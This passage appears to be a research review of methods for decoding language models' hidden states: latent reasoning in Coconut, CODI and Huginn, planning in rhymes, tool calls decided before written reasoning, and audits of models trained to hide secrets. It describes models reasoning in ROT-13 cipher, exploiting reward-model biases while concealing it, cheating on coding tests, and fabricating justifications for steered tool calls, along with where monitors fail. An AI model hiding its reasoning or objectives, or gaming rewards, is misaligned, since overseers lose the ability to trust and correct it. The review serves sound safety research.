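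A verified trace may still reveal the model's mistake. In one problem, Bailey gets $5 a week for 8 weeks and ends up with $100, so she started with 100 − 40 = 60 dollars. Coconut answered 140, and the lens ranked 140 above 60 at several latent thoughts, so a reader could see that the model had added the 40 instead of subtracting it.

But for safety purposes, the method fails where people would need it most. When a model doesn't solve a problem in the expected way, the search usually signals that something is wrong without explaining what the model did. In the other cases, an investigator already has a fair idea. The search can also propose only arithmetic steps, so it would miss any other kind, and nobody could calculate how a coding agent's hidden state should change after an edit. Miscalculation is also a poor substitute for misconduct, because a model that skilfully pursues the wrong goal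 might leave a perfectly readable trace or none at all, and these experiments don't indicate which.

### The same patterns in control models

Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues tested whether readable patterns in latent thoughts come from latent reasoning in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (June 2026). They trained Coconut and CODI models based on GPT-2 and compared them with models that lacked some part of the supposed mechanism. One was a pause model, which followed Coconut's training stages but received fixed placeholder inputs instead of its own hidden states. Another was a Coconut model that was sometimes trained on the stages out of order.

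On arithmetic, the logit lens decoded correct intermediate results from the pause model more often than from CODI. GPT-2 trained only on written reasoning also showed a step-by-step pattern like CODI's. On logic puzzles, the pause model reproduced a pattern that Hao and colleagues had taken as a sign of search in Coconut. The out-of-order model showed the reverse pattern, even though it did feed its hidden states back.

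Aswal and colleagues then removed the latent thoughts and measured accuracy again:

| Model | Logic puzzles | Thoughts removed | Arithmetic | Thoughts removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0% | 97.8% | 35.7% | 7.7% |
| Coconut, stages out of order | 96.0% | 91.8% | 30.8% | 39.1% |
| CODI | 80.0% | 80.0% | 41.8% | 25.6% |
| Pause model | 95.4% | 95.6% | 26.4% | 21.4% |

On the logic puzzles, the thoughts made almost no difference to three of the models. On arithmetic, Coconut depended on them heavily, while the out-of-order model did better without them. The out-of-order model's thoughts still influenced its output when they were present. When the researchers corrupted the question and restored all the thoughts from a clean run, its output moved most of the way back towards normal, as did the outputs of Coconut and CODI. Aswal and colleagues conclude that influence is a matter of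 degree and that people should treat latent thoughts as "hidden computation, not hidden explanation".

This weakens the claim that feeding hidden states back creates the readable numbers. The numbers could still be real intermediate results, because the pause model may also compute 40 on the way to 70. Someone monitoring a model needs to know whether its answer depends on the decoded number, regardless of which kind of training put the number there. Dilgren and Wiegreffe's verification leaves that open because their edits change the question. A decoded number that changes as predicted must depend on the question, but the model could still reach its answer by another route. The CODI patching experiments directly address whether the answer depends on the number, though only on template problems.

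*What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching* (2026) makes the same objection to trace searches and tests a model with a built-in decoder that turns latent thoughts into written steps. The decoded text contained every expected intermediate result in the right order on about half of the questions, more often than for any model without such a decoder. When an edit to the question changed an intermediate value, the decoded steps usually showed the new value, and the answer followed the decoded steps far more often than in the other models. This is encouraging, but the steps and the answer could each be responding independently to the edited question. *Think in Latent, Explain in Language* (2026), which describes a model for images and text that decodes its own latent thoughts, points out the more basic difficulty that such thoughts have no correct human-readable version to train on.

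### Does a latent thought hold several paths?

Hao and colleagues argued that a latent thought can hold several possible next steps at once. Coconut could then explore every branch of a puzzle in parallel and gradually drop the bad ones. A decoder might be able to find these rejected options by reading the branches before they disappeared.

*The Illusion of Superposition?* (Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach, 2026) gives an example in which all daxes are both wugs and zugs, and all wugs are blickets. Rex is a dax, and the model has to decide whether Rex is a blicket or a gorple. A model that follows both branches should first give weight to "wug" and "zug", then to "blicket", while one that follows a single path should give weight to "wug" and then "blicket". If "blicket" has the most weight from the start, the model has probably found the answer before its first latent thought.

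In Coconut on GPT-2, the final answer ranked highest from the beginning. The model was right 99.0% of the time with its latent thoughts and 96.6% without them. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues saw signs of parallel paths only in small models trained from scratch on a simplified version of the puzzles. In a two-layer model, the correct next step had the most weight at intermediate thoughts, but the wrong branches kept a substantial share. Removing the latent thoughts reduced its accuracy from 94.5% to 13.8%. A twelve-layer model trained in the same way showed no such progression, and it scored 61.6% with latent thoughts and 63.0% without them. Larger models seem more likely to find a shortcut.

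Even the two-layer result is limited evidence that the model weighs options. Weight on both "wug" and "zug" could reflect uncertainty about the next step, without the model exploring either branch further. Removing every thought shows that the model needs them, but the wrong branches may still contribute nothing.

*Interpreting Latent CoT Reasoning as Dynamical Systems* (2026) uses the geometry of the hidden states to reach the opposite conclusion. Coconut's states stay spread out in later steps, which the paper interprets as the model retaining all the paths, while CODI's settle into two clusters. But the spread doesn't show which path any state represents, and the thought-removal results make the interpretation harder to accept.

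Rizvi-Martel and colleagues also tested much larger models with Soft Thinking, a method that needs no training. It feeds the model a blend of likely tokens, weighted by probability, instead of a single token. In QwQ-32B, which has about 32 billion parameters, replacing the blend with its most likely token barely changed the hidden states (their average cosine similarity was 0.996, where 1 means the same direction). However, one token usually dominated the blend already, so the model had little to hold in parallel.

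### Reading models that repeat their layers

Huginn's hidden states have been harder to decode. *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (2025) examined them on arithmetic problems, using the logit lens and a variant that uses Huginn's last layers. It found little evidence that the model reasons in ordered steps, but did not rule this out.

Wang and Reid tried the J-lens on Huginn and on Ouro-2.6B, which runs all 48 of its layers four times. A single lens aimed at the final state didn't work, because the average effect that the J-lens measures faded after about two repeats of Huginn's block, so they fitted a separate lens to the end of each repeat. On a prompt asking for the capital of the country famous for sushi, these lenses showed "Tokyo" from the second or third repeat until the last.

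Huginn apparently keeps recomputing its answer rather than working it out early and storing it. Wang and Reid tested this by replacing the input that the block receives at every repeat with the input from a different prompt. The output switched to the new prompt's answer in all 30 tests, even when they replaced the input for only the last four of 16 repeats. A steady readout can therefore wrongly suggest that the model has stored its answer.

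Other interventions gave mixed results. When Wang and Reid replaced a word that Huginn was about to output with another, the new word reached its top five predictions 98% of the time, but the intervention may simply have made that word more likely. They also swapped an intermediate concept and checked whether the final answer changed to match. It did in only 13% of trials, partly because Huginn is a weak model that answered just 44% of these questions correctly without interference. In Ouro, the answer changed to match in 38% of trials when they maintained the swap through all the remaining loops, but in only 21% to 29% when they made it in one loop. After an early swap, later loops tended to restore the original answer.

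Ouro also gives the closest example in these experiments of a rejected option that can be read from hidden states. Wang and Reid asked Ouro and Huginn which currency the boot-shaped country used before 2002, and Ouro correctly answered "the Italian lira". "Euro" appeared at 259 combinations of layer and position in Ouro's second loop, then fell to 188. "Italy" rose from 177 to 390 over the four loops. Huginn answered "Euro", and "Italy" hardly appeared in its hidden states. Ouro's pattern is consistent with a model dropping a plausible wrong answer as it works out the right one. But it comes from one question, and nobody tested whether "Euro" had any effect.

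Wang and Reid warn that the J-lens can't distinguish an idea a model lacks from one it holds but isn't using. When they asked the models to bring a concept to mind, the readout did not change. They attribute this to how the lens measures influence on the output. Since the lens uses an average over many texts, this limitation should apply mainly to ideas stored in a form that rarely affects what the model says. These might include an option that an agent has set aside for later.

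### Reasoning in cipher

A model could also hide its reasoning by writing it in a form that people can't read. Fang and Marks (2025), in *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability*, trained a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 to reason in ROT-13, a cipher that moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet, so "Paris" becomes "Cnevf". The model still answered in English. ROT-13 is easy to reverse once recognized, so the researchers could check the output of a decoder that had no information about the cipher.

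Fang and Marks asked 50 questions about state capitals. One asked for the capital of the state where the first American woman in space was born. To answer, the model has to identify Sally Ride and then California. As the model wrote each scrambled word, the logit lens often showed the English word in the later layers, with the best results around layer 58 of 80. They kept the tokens that the lens gave with high confidence, dropped repeats, and had a small language model turn the fragments into readable prose. A larger model compared these reconstructions with the true reasoning and rated them well above mismatched transcripts and above the raw cipher text.

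The fragments are fairly convincing. For a question about the US president in 1905, they include "Roosevelt was born New York City" and "Albany capital", along with signs that the model double-checked its answer. The polished version is less convincing, because a language model could fill in the usual reasoning once the fragments revealed the question. Fang and Marks did not report how well the language model would do from the question alone. Their training method may also have made the task easier. They trained the model on its own English reasoning converted to ROT-13, so it could keep thinking in English and apply the cipher at the end. A private code that emerged through reinforcement learning might not correspond to English as closely.

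### Small models and short problems

Most of this evidence comes from models far smaller than the ones people use:

| System | Parameters | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Coconut and CODI | 124 million to 4 billion | School arithmetic, logic puzzles, common-sense questions |
| Ouro and Huginn | 2.6 billion and 3.5 billion | Short factual questions, simple arithmetic, naming and recalling words |
| Soft Thinking | 1.5 billion to 70 billion | School and competition mathematics |
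| ROT-13 model | 70 billion | Capitals of US states |

The 4-billion-parameter Coconut and CODI models come from *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a study of how latent thoughts affect one another. Dilgren and Wiegreffe's trace search only covered models of up to about one billion parameters. The two larger systems in the table started as ordinary models that reason in words, and neither learned to feed its hidden states back in as input.

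Training may matter as much as size. Coconut and CODI both learned from written solutions, which probably led them to store intermediate results in a form that the logit lens can read. Dilgren and Wiegreffe acknowledge that their results may depend on this kind of training, and that the same methods may fail on models that learn latent reasoning during their initial training. Huginn is the only model here that learned latent reasoning without written solutions or direct training of its intermediate states, and researchers have found the least evidence of readable steps in it. But Huginn is also a weak reasoner with an unusual design, so it isn't clear which of these differences is responsible.

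## Experiments on planning in ordinary language models

Ordinary text has no rulebook or worked solution to score a decoder against. Researchers can still guess what a model may be preparing, such as the rhyme at the end of a line, look for it in the hidden states, and check whether the model later writes it. As with the games, they can check the decoder this way only on the ending the model settles on.

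Correctly predicting later text from a model's hidden state doesn't establish that the model planned that text. The hidden state may contain information about later text only because the topic makes that text likely. If the model has a plan, the planned text should also affect the words that lead up to it. If the model chose that text from several options, its hidden states should contain the other options too, and the choice should depend on how they compare.

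### Rhymes chosen before the line begins

In 2025 a team at Anthropic gave Claude Haiku 3.5 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The team found that features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. This suggests that the model was considering possible rhymes before it began the line, rather than looking for one only when it reached the end.

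When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit". This line no longer had a comparison with "like", so the planned ending had apparently shaped the words leading up to it. The researchers also injected "rabbit" or "green" into 25 other poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word 70% of the time. They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. In the others, the model may not have planned, or the method may have missed the plan.

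Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the experiment on Claude Opus 4.6 with an NLA, the pair of models that describes a hidden state in words and rebuilds it from the description. The description at the line break mentioned "rabbit" many times, but it also included invented details, such as a request for help with rhymes and a line about painting in a white jacket. The researchers already knew which word to look for, but the repetition would have been a good clue even if they hadn't.

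They then edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". To steer the model, they added the difference Δ between the two rebuilt states to its own state h at the line break:

h′ = h + α · |h| · Δ / |Δ|

Here α sets the size of the change relative to the length of h. With a large enough α, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit". The most common endings became "mouse", as in "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse", and "house", in about equal numbers.

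The steering worked only about half the time, and some of the results were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest three possible reasons. The plan may matter most at a different layer from the one the NLA reads, it may be spread across several tokens, or the NLA may have rebuilt it imperfectly. In all three cases, the NLA's description could still be right that the model was planning to use "rabbit". The choice of "mouse" may also have contributed, because it doesn't rhyme with "grab it" and so conflicted with the first line, which the model could still read. Replacing "rabbit" with another word that rhymes would have been a fairer test.

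The successes are also open to question. "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse" keeps the first five words of the original line, so the edit may only have made a word more likely, as with the swap from soccer to rugby. Haiku's switch to "a powerful habit" is better evidence of planning because the words before the rhyme changed too.

### Definitions of planning

Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, turned this reasoning into a formal test. Suppose a model is about to write one token, which we can call the next token, and will write a target token some way after it. A sparse autoencoder feature at an earlier position counts as planning for the target if it meets two conditions:

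- **Future-token encoding:** when the researchers apply the logit lens to the feature's direction d, the target is among the top tokens.
- **Precursor influence:** when they subtract α · d from the hidden state at that position and let the model continue, the next token changes, at least one token between it and the target changes, and the target disappears from the text.

In the Haiku couplet, the next token could be "like" and the target "rabbit". Suppressing "rabbit" at the line break replaced "like", changed the words after it and removed "rabbit", which would meet the second condition. A feature that encodes the target but affects the text only immediately before the target counts as improvisation. The test is inconclusive if the target already appears in the prompt or if the steering produces nonsense.

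Nainani and colleagues gave the carrot line to Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. The model wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". No feature met both conditions. The features for "habit" mattered only at the last word, where it seemed to combine clues about sound with clues about compulsion from "had to grab".

They also ran the test on 60 short programming problems that the model could solve. The test classified 13 as planning and 11 as improvisation, and left the other 36 unlabeled. In one planning case, the model had to sort pairs by their second element, which has index 1 in Python. A feature pointing to "1" was already active at the word "sorted". When the researchers suppressed this feature, the model closed the bracket instead of writing a comma and adding the sorting rule, and the program failed the problem's test.

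The comma is a good example because it makes sense only if something follows it. But the earliest "1" feature was in the model's first layer, where the model has barely processed the context, so it may reflect a general association between sorting and a later "1" more than a decision about this program.

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, similarly divide planning into forward planning, which is forming a representation of the target, and backward planning, which is using that representation to write the words in between. They found signs of planning in all 23 open models they tested, which ranged from 1 billion to 32 billion parameters, whereas Nainani and colleagues had concluded that planning is not universal.

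The researchers targeted a rhyme family, such as words that rhyme with "light", rather than a single word. They averaged the hidden states at the end of 85 lines from the target family, subtracted the average for another family, and added 1.5 times the difference at the end of a new line. In most models, the next line then rhymed with the target family about as often as the model normally rhymed.

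That result alone can't distinguish planning from improvisation. Steering at a line's last word can make the model treat "wing" as if it sounded like "light". A model that improvised would then look for a rhyme with "light" when it reached the end of the next line. So Maar and colleagues also tested the words in between. They removed the last word of each second line and asked the model to fill it in without seeing the first line. For example, "Soaring above where true joy will" leads to "sing", while the steered version, "Soaring above bathed in a golden", leads to "light". Every model restored the original rhyme family more often than chance. For steered lines, the models restored the new family at similar rates.

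They found the same pattern in answers to questions. Steering a model from "eye" towards "heart" at the question mark should also make it write "a" instead of "an". The articles shifted in the expected direction in all 23 models, although choosing the right article usually requires planning only a word or so ahead.

The two studies may not conflict. A model can choose words that lead towards an "-ight" sound without having settled on "night" or "light", and a test for one specific word could miss this. Nainani and colleagues' test also depends on the features their sparse autoencoders happened to learn, so their negative result for Gemma-2-2B is fairly weak evidence.

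### Where the rhyme is stored

A decoder may find a planned rhyme at a position the model doesn't use. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, tested this in 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, with up to 70 billion parameters. They trained linear probes to predict the rhyme from the hidden state at the line break, about eight tokens before the model wrote it. In the largest model of each family, these probes clearly outperformed probes on the first token of the second line. In ordinary text, probes predicting eight tokens ahead did no better than a guess based on word frequencies, so the result was specific to rhyming.

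Ma and Rui then patched in hidden states from lines with a different ending. When they replaced the state at "fright" with one from "fear", a model ended its second line with "someone would appear". Patching the last word of the first line changed the rhyme in most models, but patching the line break did so only in Gemma-3-27B, where up to 63% of second lines switched to the new rhyme. That figure is based on only five pairs of prompts and has a 95% interval of 48% to 78%.

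When Ma and Rui replaced the line-break state at every layer at once, the rhyme switched 67% of the time in Gemma-3-27B, but only 2% in Llama-3.1-70B and 1% in Qwen3-32B, so picking the wrong layer doesn't explain the failure in the last two. Those models kept taking the rhyme from the last word of the first line. A decoder at the line break could therefore predict their rhymes correctly, but erasing the decoded rhyme there would change almost nothing.

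In Gemma-3-27B, the rhyme depended on the hidden state at the last word of the first line until around layer 30, and on the state at the line break after that. Five attention heads, which are separate components within an attention step, carried most of the rhyme information from the word to the line break. Replacing the output of those five heads at the line break switched the rhyme 57% of the time, nearly as often as replacing the whole state.

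Maar and colleagues also found that steering at the line break worked only in some models, chiefly Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B. Even in those, it worked slightly less well than steering at the last word. They suggest that some information bypasses the line break, because later positions can access the last word directly. A similar bypass could explain some of the NLA's failures on Opus 4.6, where the researchers intervened only at the line break.

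### How far ahead hidden states can be read

Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025), in *Parascopes*, tried to decode the next paragraph from the hidden states at the paragraph break before it. They worked mainly with Llama 3.2 3B and used two methods. One moves the states into an otherwise blank prompt and lets the model continue. The other trains a linear map from the states to a numerical summary of the next paragraph, which a separate model turns into text. The researchers compared the results with the paragraph that the model had actually written:

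| Source of the predicted paragraph | Average similarity (maximum 1) |
|---|---|
| Blank prompt | 0.20 |
| Hidden states moved into a blank prompt | 0.43 |
| First five tokens of the real paragraph | 0.50 |
| Hidden states with a trained map | 0.55 |
| All the preceding text | 0.82 |

The hidden states were about as informative as the paragraph's first five tokens. The trained map got at least the general field right for 76% of paragraphs, but it matched moderately detailed content for only 3%. Moving the states into a blank prompt got the field right less often (43%) but the details more often (15%). The researchers also tried to decode an outline of the entire document from the end of the prompt, but recovered little beyond its subject.

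As the last row of the table shows, someone monitoring the model would learn much more about the next paragraph by giving the model the preceding text and letting it continue than by using either decoder. Pochinkov and colleagues define planning as the presence of decodable information about future content, but this definition doesn't distinguish a plan from a likely continuation. They acknowledge that a sufficiently complex probe might infer plans that aren't there.

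*Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (October 2026) compares hidden states with the text more directly. Four models with 24 to 32 billion parameters each wrote 500 stories from the prompt "Write a long story". Another language model marked the main events and labelled each one by whether it changed something within a character, between characters or in the wider story world. The researchers then used probes on the hidden states at the end of each event to predict the types of later events.

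The probes predicted event types at least four events ahead better than a baseline based on how common each type was. But their advantage over predictors that saw only the story so far was clear only for the next event. Without the second comparison, the look-ahead would have seemed several times longer. The text-only predictors may also have missed some of the information in the text.

The researchers also steered OLMo-3.1-32B along the probe's direction for events between characters. At one strength, this raised the share of such events by 17 percentage points, and steering the opposite way lowered it by 24 points. In Gemma, whose future events were the easiest to decode, the same method failed and often degraded the writing. The steering continued throughout each story, so the OLMo result doesn't show that the state at the end of one event determines the next.

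How far a model looks ahead also depends on the task. In *Internal Planning in Language Models*, Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) trained small models on an artificial grammar and on puzzles that required finding a path through a network. They compressed the hidden states from the prompt into short codes and measured how much information these codes shared with the states from which the model later picked each token.

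On the grammar, the shared information fell to about a fifth of its starting level within ten tokens. On the path puzzles, it didn't fall steadily. For short paths, the prompt's hidden states contained more information about the second intermediate stop than about the first. This could mean the model worked backwards from the goal, but the researchers point out that the later stop may just be easier to determine.

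### Tool calls decided before the written reasoning

An early decision would matter most for safety if the model made it before writing the reasoning that a monitor reads. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) studied whether a model decides to call a tool (an outside program such as a weather service) before it writes any reasoning. They tested two small open models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, on two sets of questions, When2Call and BFCL. Some questions needed a tool, while others gave the model only unsuitable tools.

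Linear probes used the hidden state just before the first word of reasoning to predict whether the model would call a tool. Their AUC was above 0.90 in all four combinations of model and question set, and above 0.95 in three. The probes became less accurate about 5% of the way through the reasoning but were almost perfect by the end. The early prediction matched the final one more than 80% of the time.

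The researchers then averaged the early hidden states that preceded tool calls and subtracted the average for cases without one. They added this direction to encourage tool calls or subtracted it to suppress them. At the strongest setting, the decision flipped at these rates:

| Model and questions | Tool call suppressed | Tool call added |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 26% | 53% |
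| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 58% | 79% |

Directions from an unrelated true-or-false task flipped no decisions, so the effect wasn't caused by disturbance alone.

The written reasoning often justified the new decision. In one example, a user asked Qwen to play "Baby Shark", but the only tool set the volume. Without steering, Qwen explained that it couldn't play the song. With steering, it reasoned that the user must want the volume tool and set the volume to 100. Two other language models classified the steered responses. They agreed on 58 cases in which Qwen switched to calling a tool on When2Call, and in 53 of these they found that it had invented facts, settings or user wishes to support the call. A monitor that read this reasoning would see an argument for the tool call but not the steering that caused it.

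This is good evidence that the direction influences the decision, but weaker evidence that the model decides before it reasons. The request and the list of tools often make it obvious whether a suitable tool exists, so the probe may be detecting a good match between them. The study doesn't report the natural comparison, a predictor that reads only the prompt.

The steering results don't show when the model made its decision either. The researchers took the direction from the state before the reasoning, but applied it while the model read the prompt and throughout its response, so it could have affected the reasoning itself. Consistent with this, adding the direction on When2Call produced a tool call in 62% of cases when Qwen reasoned in writing, but in only 29% when it answered without reasoning. Changing only the state before the reasoning would be a better test of whether the model had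 already decided.

### Anticipating text and choosing among options

Information about the future can be useful to a model without being part of a plan. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* cites a distinction between "pre-caching", in which a model computes something now for later use, and "breadcrumbs", which are information that the model needs for the current word and that also helps with later ones. For example, if two characters are quarrelling, the model needs to represent the quarrel to write the current sentence, and the quarrel also makes another event between them more likely.

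The rhyme experiments are the best at separating planning from anticipation. Decoding accuracy can't separate the two, even when it exceeds a text-only predictor's. The Haiku study, the precursor-influence test and Maar and colleagues' fill-in test all check whether changing a future word or sound also changes the words before it. But even if the earlier words change, that doesn't show that the model weighed the target against others.

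The sound of "grab it" could activate Haiku's features for both "rabbit" and "habit" without the model comparing the two words. The team didn't test whether making "habit" a better fit for the poem would change the model's preference.

Ustaomeroglu and colleagues looked for unused options in their path puzzles. Each puzzle had two correct paths and one incorrect decoy, with no shared nodes. For puzzles that the model solved, they calculated

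ratio = I(prompt states; unused correct path) / I(prompt states; decoy)

where I is mutual information, the measure that Pimentel and colleagues used for parts of speech. A ratio above 1 means that the hidden states contained more information about the correct path the model didn't take than about the decoy. With ordinary next-token training, the ratio was 7.60 for short paths and 1.45 for long ones.

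This suggests that the model had computed something about the second path. It doesn't establish that the model compared the two paths, because the researchers measured correlations and didn't intervene. A model that only marked nodes listed next to the goal might also store more information about the unused path than about the decoy.

Nainani and colleagues found an example of competing plans and intervened on one of them. They compared the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B with the base version, which lacks that extra training. The base model solved all 11 problems on which the tuned model had improvised, but only 7 of the 13 on which the tuned model had planned. One of the problems it failed required the formula n(n + 1)(n + 2)/6. The base model had features pointing to "2", which appears in the correct formula, and to "-", which doesn't, and it wrote 1 + 2(n − 1). When the researchers suppressed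 the features for "-", it wrote the correct formula.

The researchers interpret this as a choice between two plans, in which the incorrect plan won until they removed it. If so, the "2" features would be decodable evidence of an option the model didn't choose. But the incorrect formula also contains a 2, so those features may have represented the 2 in the formula the model wrote.

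## Tests on models trained to hide something

Researchers can check a decoder against a known answer by training a model to hide something they have chosen. They might train a copy of the coding agent to delete certain tests and deny it, then give it to someone who has a decoder but doesn't know the secret. Researchers call a model with a deliberately planted trait a model organism, after the mice and fruit flies that biologists study. This setup is closer to a monitor's position than a board game is, because the model is an ordinary language model and the secret is in its weights, not in the text it reads.

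### Secret words and hidden instructions

Karvonen and colleagues tried activation oracles on several models trained to hide information. Twenty copies of Google's Gemma-2-9B had each learned to play Taboo, giving hints about one word, such as "gold" or "moon", without ever saying it. Other copies had learned to answer as if all users were of one gender, but to deny knowing the user's gender. A version of Llama-3.3-70B had learned to follow extra instructions without revealing them. These instructions were written in base64, a standard way of encoding text as strings of letters and digits.

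The oracles were trained only on the original models, before any secret was added. The researchers recorded hidden states from prompts that had failed to make the model reveal its secret, then asked the oracle directly what the secret was. The oracle gave the correct Taboo word 21% of the time, against 4% for the best earlier method of reading hidden states. The margin was smaller on the encoded instructions (59% against 52%). On two of the three secrets, the oracles also beat the best method that relies only on prompting, which has the model complete a user's message that begins with words like "The secret is".

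In a fourth test, the models had learned to give bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports. The oracle received the difference between each model's hidden states and the original model's, and an AI auditor used the oracle's descriptions to guess what had changed. The auditor scored about 2 out of 5, the same as with an earlier method that needed tuning over roughly 100 runs. A score of 2 means the auditor identified the subject of the training but not that anything was wrong with the model. Karvonen and colleagues count the oracles as the best method on three of the four tasks, including this one, where the two methods tied.

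An oracle that gets four Taboo words in five wrong is of limited use unless its user can tell which answers to trust. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) suggest asking repeatedly and checking whether the answers agree. In their version of the Taboo test, single answers were right 46.6% of the time. When they accepted an answer only if at least eight out of ten samples agreed, they kept 19.4% of the cases, and 94.3% of those answers were right.

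Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) can also find Taboo words. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tests NLAs on secret-keeping copies of the models they were trained to describe, without retraining the NLAs. When three copies of the same base model read identical text, the NLA gave three different answers. Since the text was the same, the NLA must have found a difference in the hidden states.

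### An audit with and without the training data

A team at Anthropic trained a variant of Claude Haiku 3.5 to hide something more complicated than a single word. The team first trained it on documents about an invented Oxford study, which listed 52 biases supposedly shared by all reward models, the models that grade a language model's answers during training. The biases included a preference for recipes containing chocolate and an aversion to advising people to see a doctor. The team then trained Haiku to exploit 47 of these biases and conceal this. Anthropic's *Auditing hidden objectives* describes a blind game in which four teams of researchers investigated such a model, and three of them discovered its objective.

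Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave the investigation to an AI agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The agent could talk to the model and, depending on the run, use an NLA, a sparse autoencoder or a search of the training data. To succeed, the agent had to establish that the model knew about reward-model biases as a documented phenomenon, not just list odd habits.

Without training data, agents with an NLA found this root cause in 12% of runs, while agents limited to conversation or a sparse autoencoder almost never did, according to The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem*. In a typical success, the agent asked for a recipe, got one with chocolate in it, and found NLA descriptions of the chocolate as a known bias of reward models. The sparse autoencoder had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for reward-model bias in general. In earlier audits, sparse autoencoders helped only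 when their own training data included the invented study, so they may have mainly been a way to search that data.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained both tools on generic text this time, but the NLA still had an advantage. They built it from a copy of the secret-keeping model, so its weights already contained information about the invented study. When given a hidden state about chocolate in a recipe, the NLA might have drawn the connection to reward models from its own weights. Testing an NLA built from ordinary Haiku 3.5 would help show whether the connection came from those weights or from the hidden state. The difference matters mainly to someone who wants to know what the model was computing at that moment, rather than just expose the secret.

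The value of the NLA also depended on which training data the agent could search. When the agent could search data from every stage of training, adding an NLA raised its success rate. When it could search only data from the first stage, it usually looked up "reward model", found the invented study almost at once and gained nothing from the NLA. Agents with only first-stage data did better than those with all the data, apparently because those with all the data assumed the problem came from later training and searched there.

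Success also depended on which layer the NLA read. The successful NLA read a layer just before the middle of the model, where earlier research had found a feature for reward-model bias. NLAs that read a layer two-thirds of the way through often mentioned individual biases but never reward models. The researchers used the two-thirds depth in their general evaluations, so an auditor without the earlier research could easily have picked the wrong layer.

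The grading may also have helped the NLA. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues added a clause to an existing rubric to give credit for evidence from the model's internals, because they thought the original undervalued it. They adjusted the rubric until its grades matched their own judgments of 22 reports, then froze it. This is a reasonable way to calibrate a grader, but people who hope a particular tool will work should ideally not set the standard.

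### Deception words in the Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens isn't trained on descriptions, so it has less opportunity to add outside knowledge. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues applied it to the same kind of reward-bias model. They read the hidden states at the start of each response and checked whether "reward" or "bias" was among the lens's top 25 words. One or both appeared consistently, even when the prompt was "What is 17 times 23?" Neither word appeared when they applied the lens to a model without the planted objective, or when they used the logit lens on the model that had it.

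Another test used a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks and then become more broadly dishonest. The researchers counted how often words such as "fake", "trick" and "secretly" appeared among the top ten decoded words on 40 ordinary coding prompts. One prompt asked for a function to check credit card numbers, with no tests to cheat on. At the first word of the reply, the honest model's list contained "code", "request" and "prompt", while the dishonest model's was full of deception words. Prompts unrelated to coding produced no such signal, and the model did not misbehave on them either.

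The words "fake" and "secretly" don't necessarily show that the model intended to deceive. The signal was already strong at an earlier stage, when the model had been trained on documents about cheating but had not yet had any reinforcement learning on coding tasks. Coding prompts may have triggered associations with those documents. Later training to cheat strengthened the signal, which suggests that it partly reflects the behaviour, but a monitor that relied on these words couldn't distinguish a model that planned to cheat from one that had been trained on many documents about cheating.

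The researchers also knew which words to count. In the reward-bias model, "reward" and "bias" appeared among words such as "assistant", "chat" and "bot", and an investigator who didn't know the secret might have overlooked them. If the investigator had access to an earlier version of the model, comparing the word lists from the two versions would make the new words stand out.

### Could the decoder manage without the hidden states?

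Some decoders may succeed just by recovering the input text. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested this on a benchmark that earlier studies had used to promote such decoders. In a typical item, the model processes a text about the United States, and the decoder is asked for the country's currency. The word "dollar" isn't in the text, but any language model given "United States" can supply it.

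They compared a LatentQA decoder and Patchscopes with a language model that saw the text and no hidden states. The scores are averages over six kinds of fact:

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|
| LatentQA decoder | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Patchscopes | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Text only | 0.64 | 0.68 |

Li and colleagues then trained a separate model to reconstruct the text from the hidden states, and gave only the reconstruction to an ordinary language model. The language model answered 82% of the currency questions correctly, against 79% for the LatentQA decoder. On questions about which sport an athlete plays, the LatentQA decoder did better (84% against 76%). In a further test, the decoder had information that the model under study lacked, and it often used that information in its answers, so an investigator could mistake the decoder's information for the model's.

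The objection applies to benchmarks whose answers follow from the text, but it doesn't rule out reading a secret that is only in the weights. Denamganaï's *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* points out that the only facts on which a reader of hidden states can outperform a reader of the transcript are those that the hidden states contain and the text does not. Planted secrets are such facts, so the three Taboo models given the same text are a good reply to Li and colleagues, as are the invented biographies that Karvonen and colleagues used.

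Bauer and colleagues tried to account for the objection in their benchmark, AObench, which checks whether an oracle's answers change when the tokens are the same but the context differs. In another test, an oracle had to explain why a model was about to abandon a line of reasoning and backtrack. An oracle for Qwen3-8B scored 1.26 out of 5 when given the hidden state at the last token only, 1.94 with hidden states from 20 tokens, and 2.10 with 50. Qwen3-8B scored about 1.94 when answering from the full text, so the 50-token oracle scored narrowly higher, but both scores were low.

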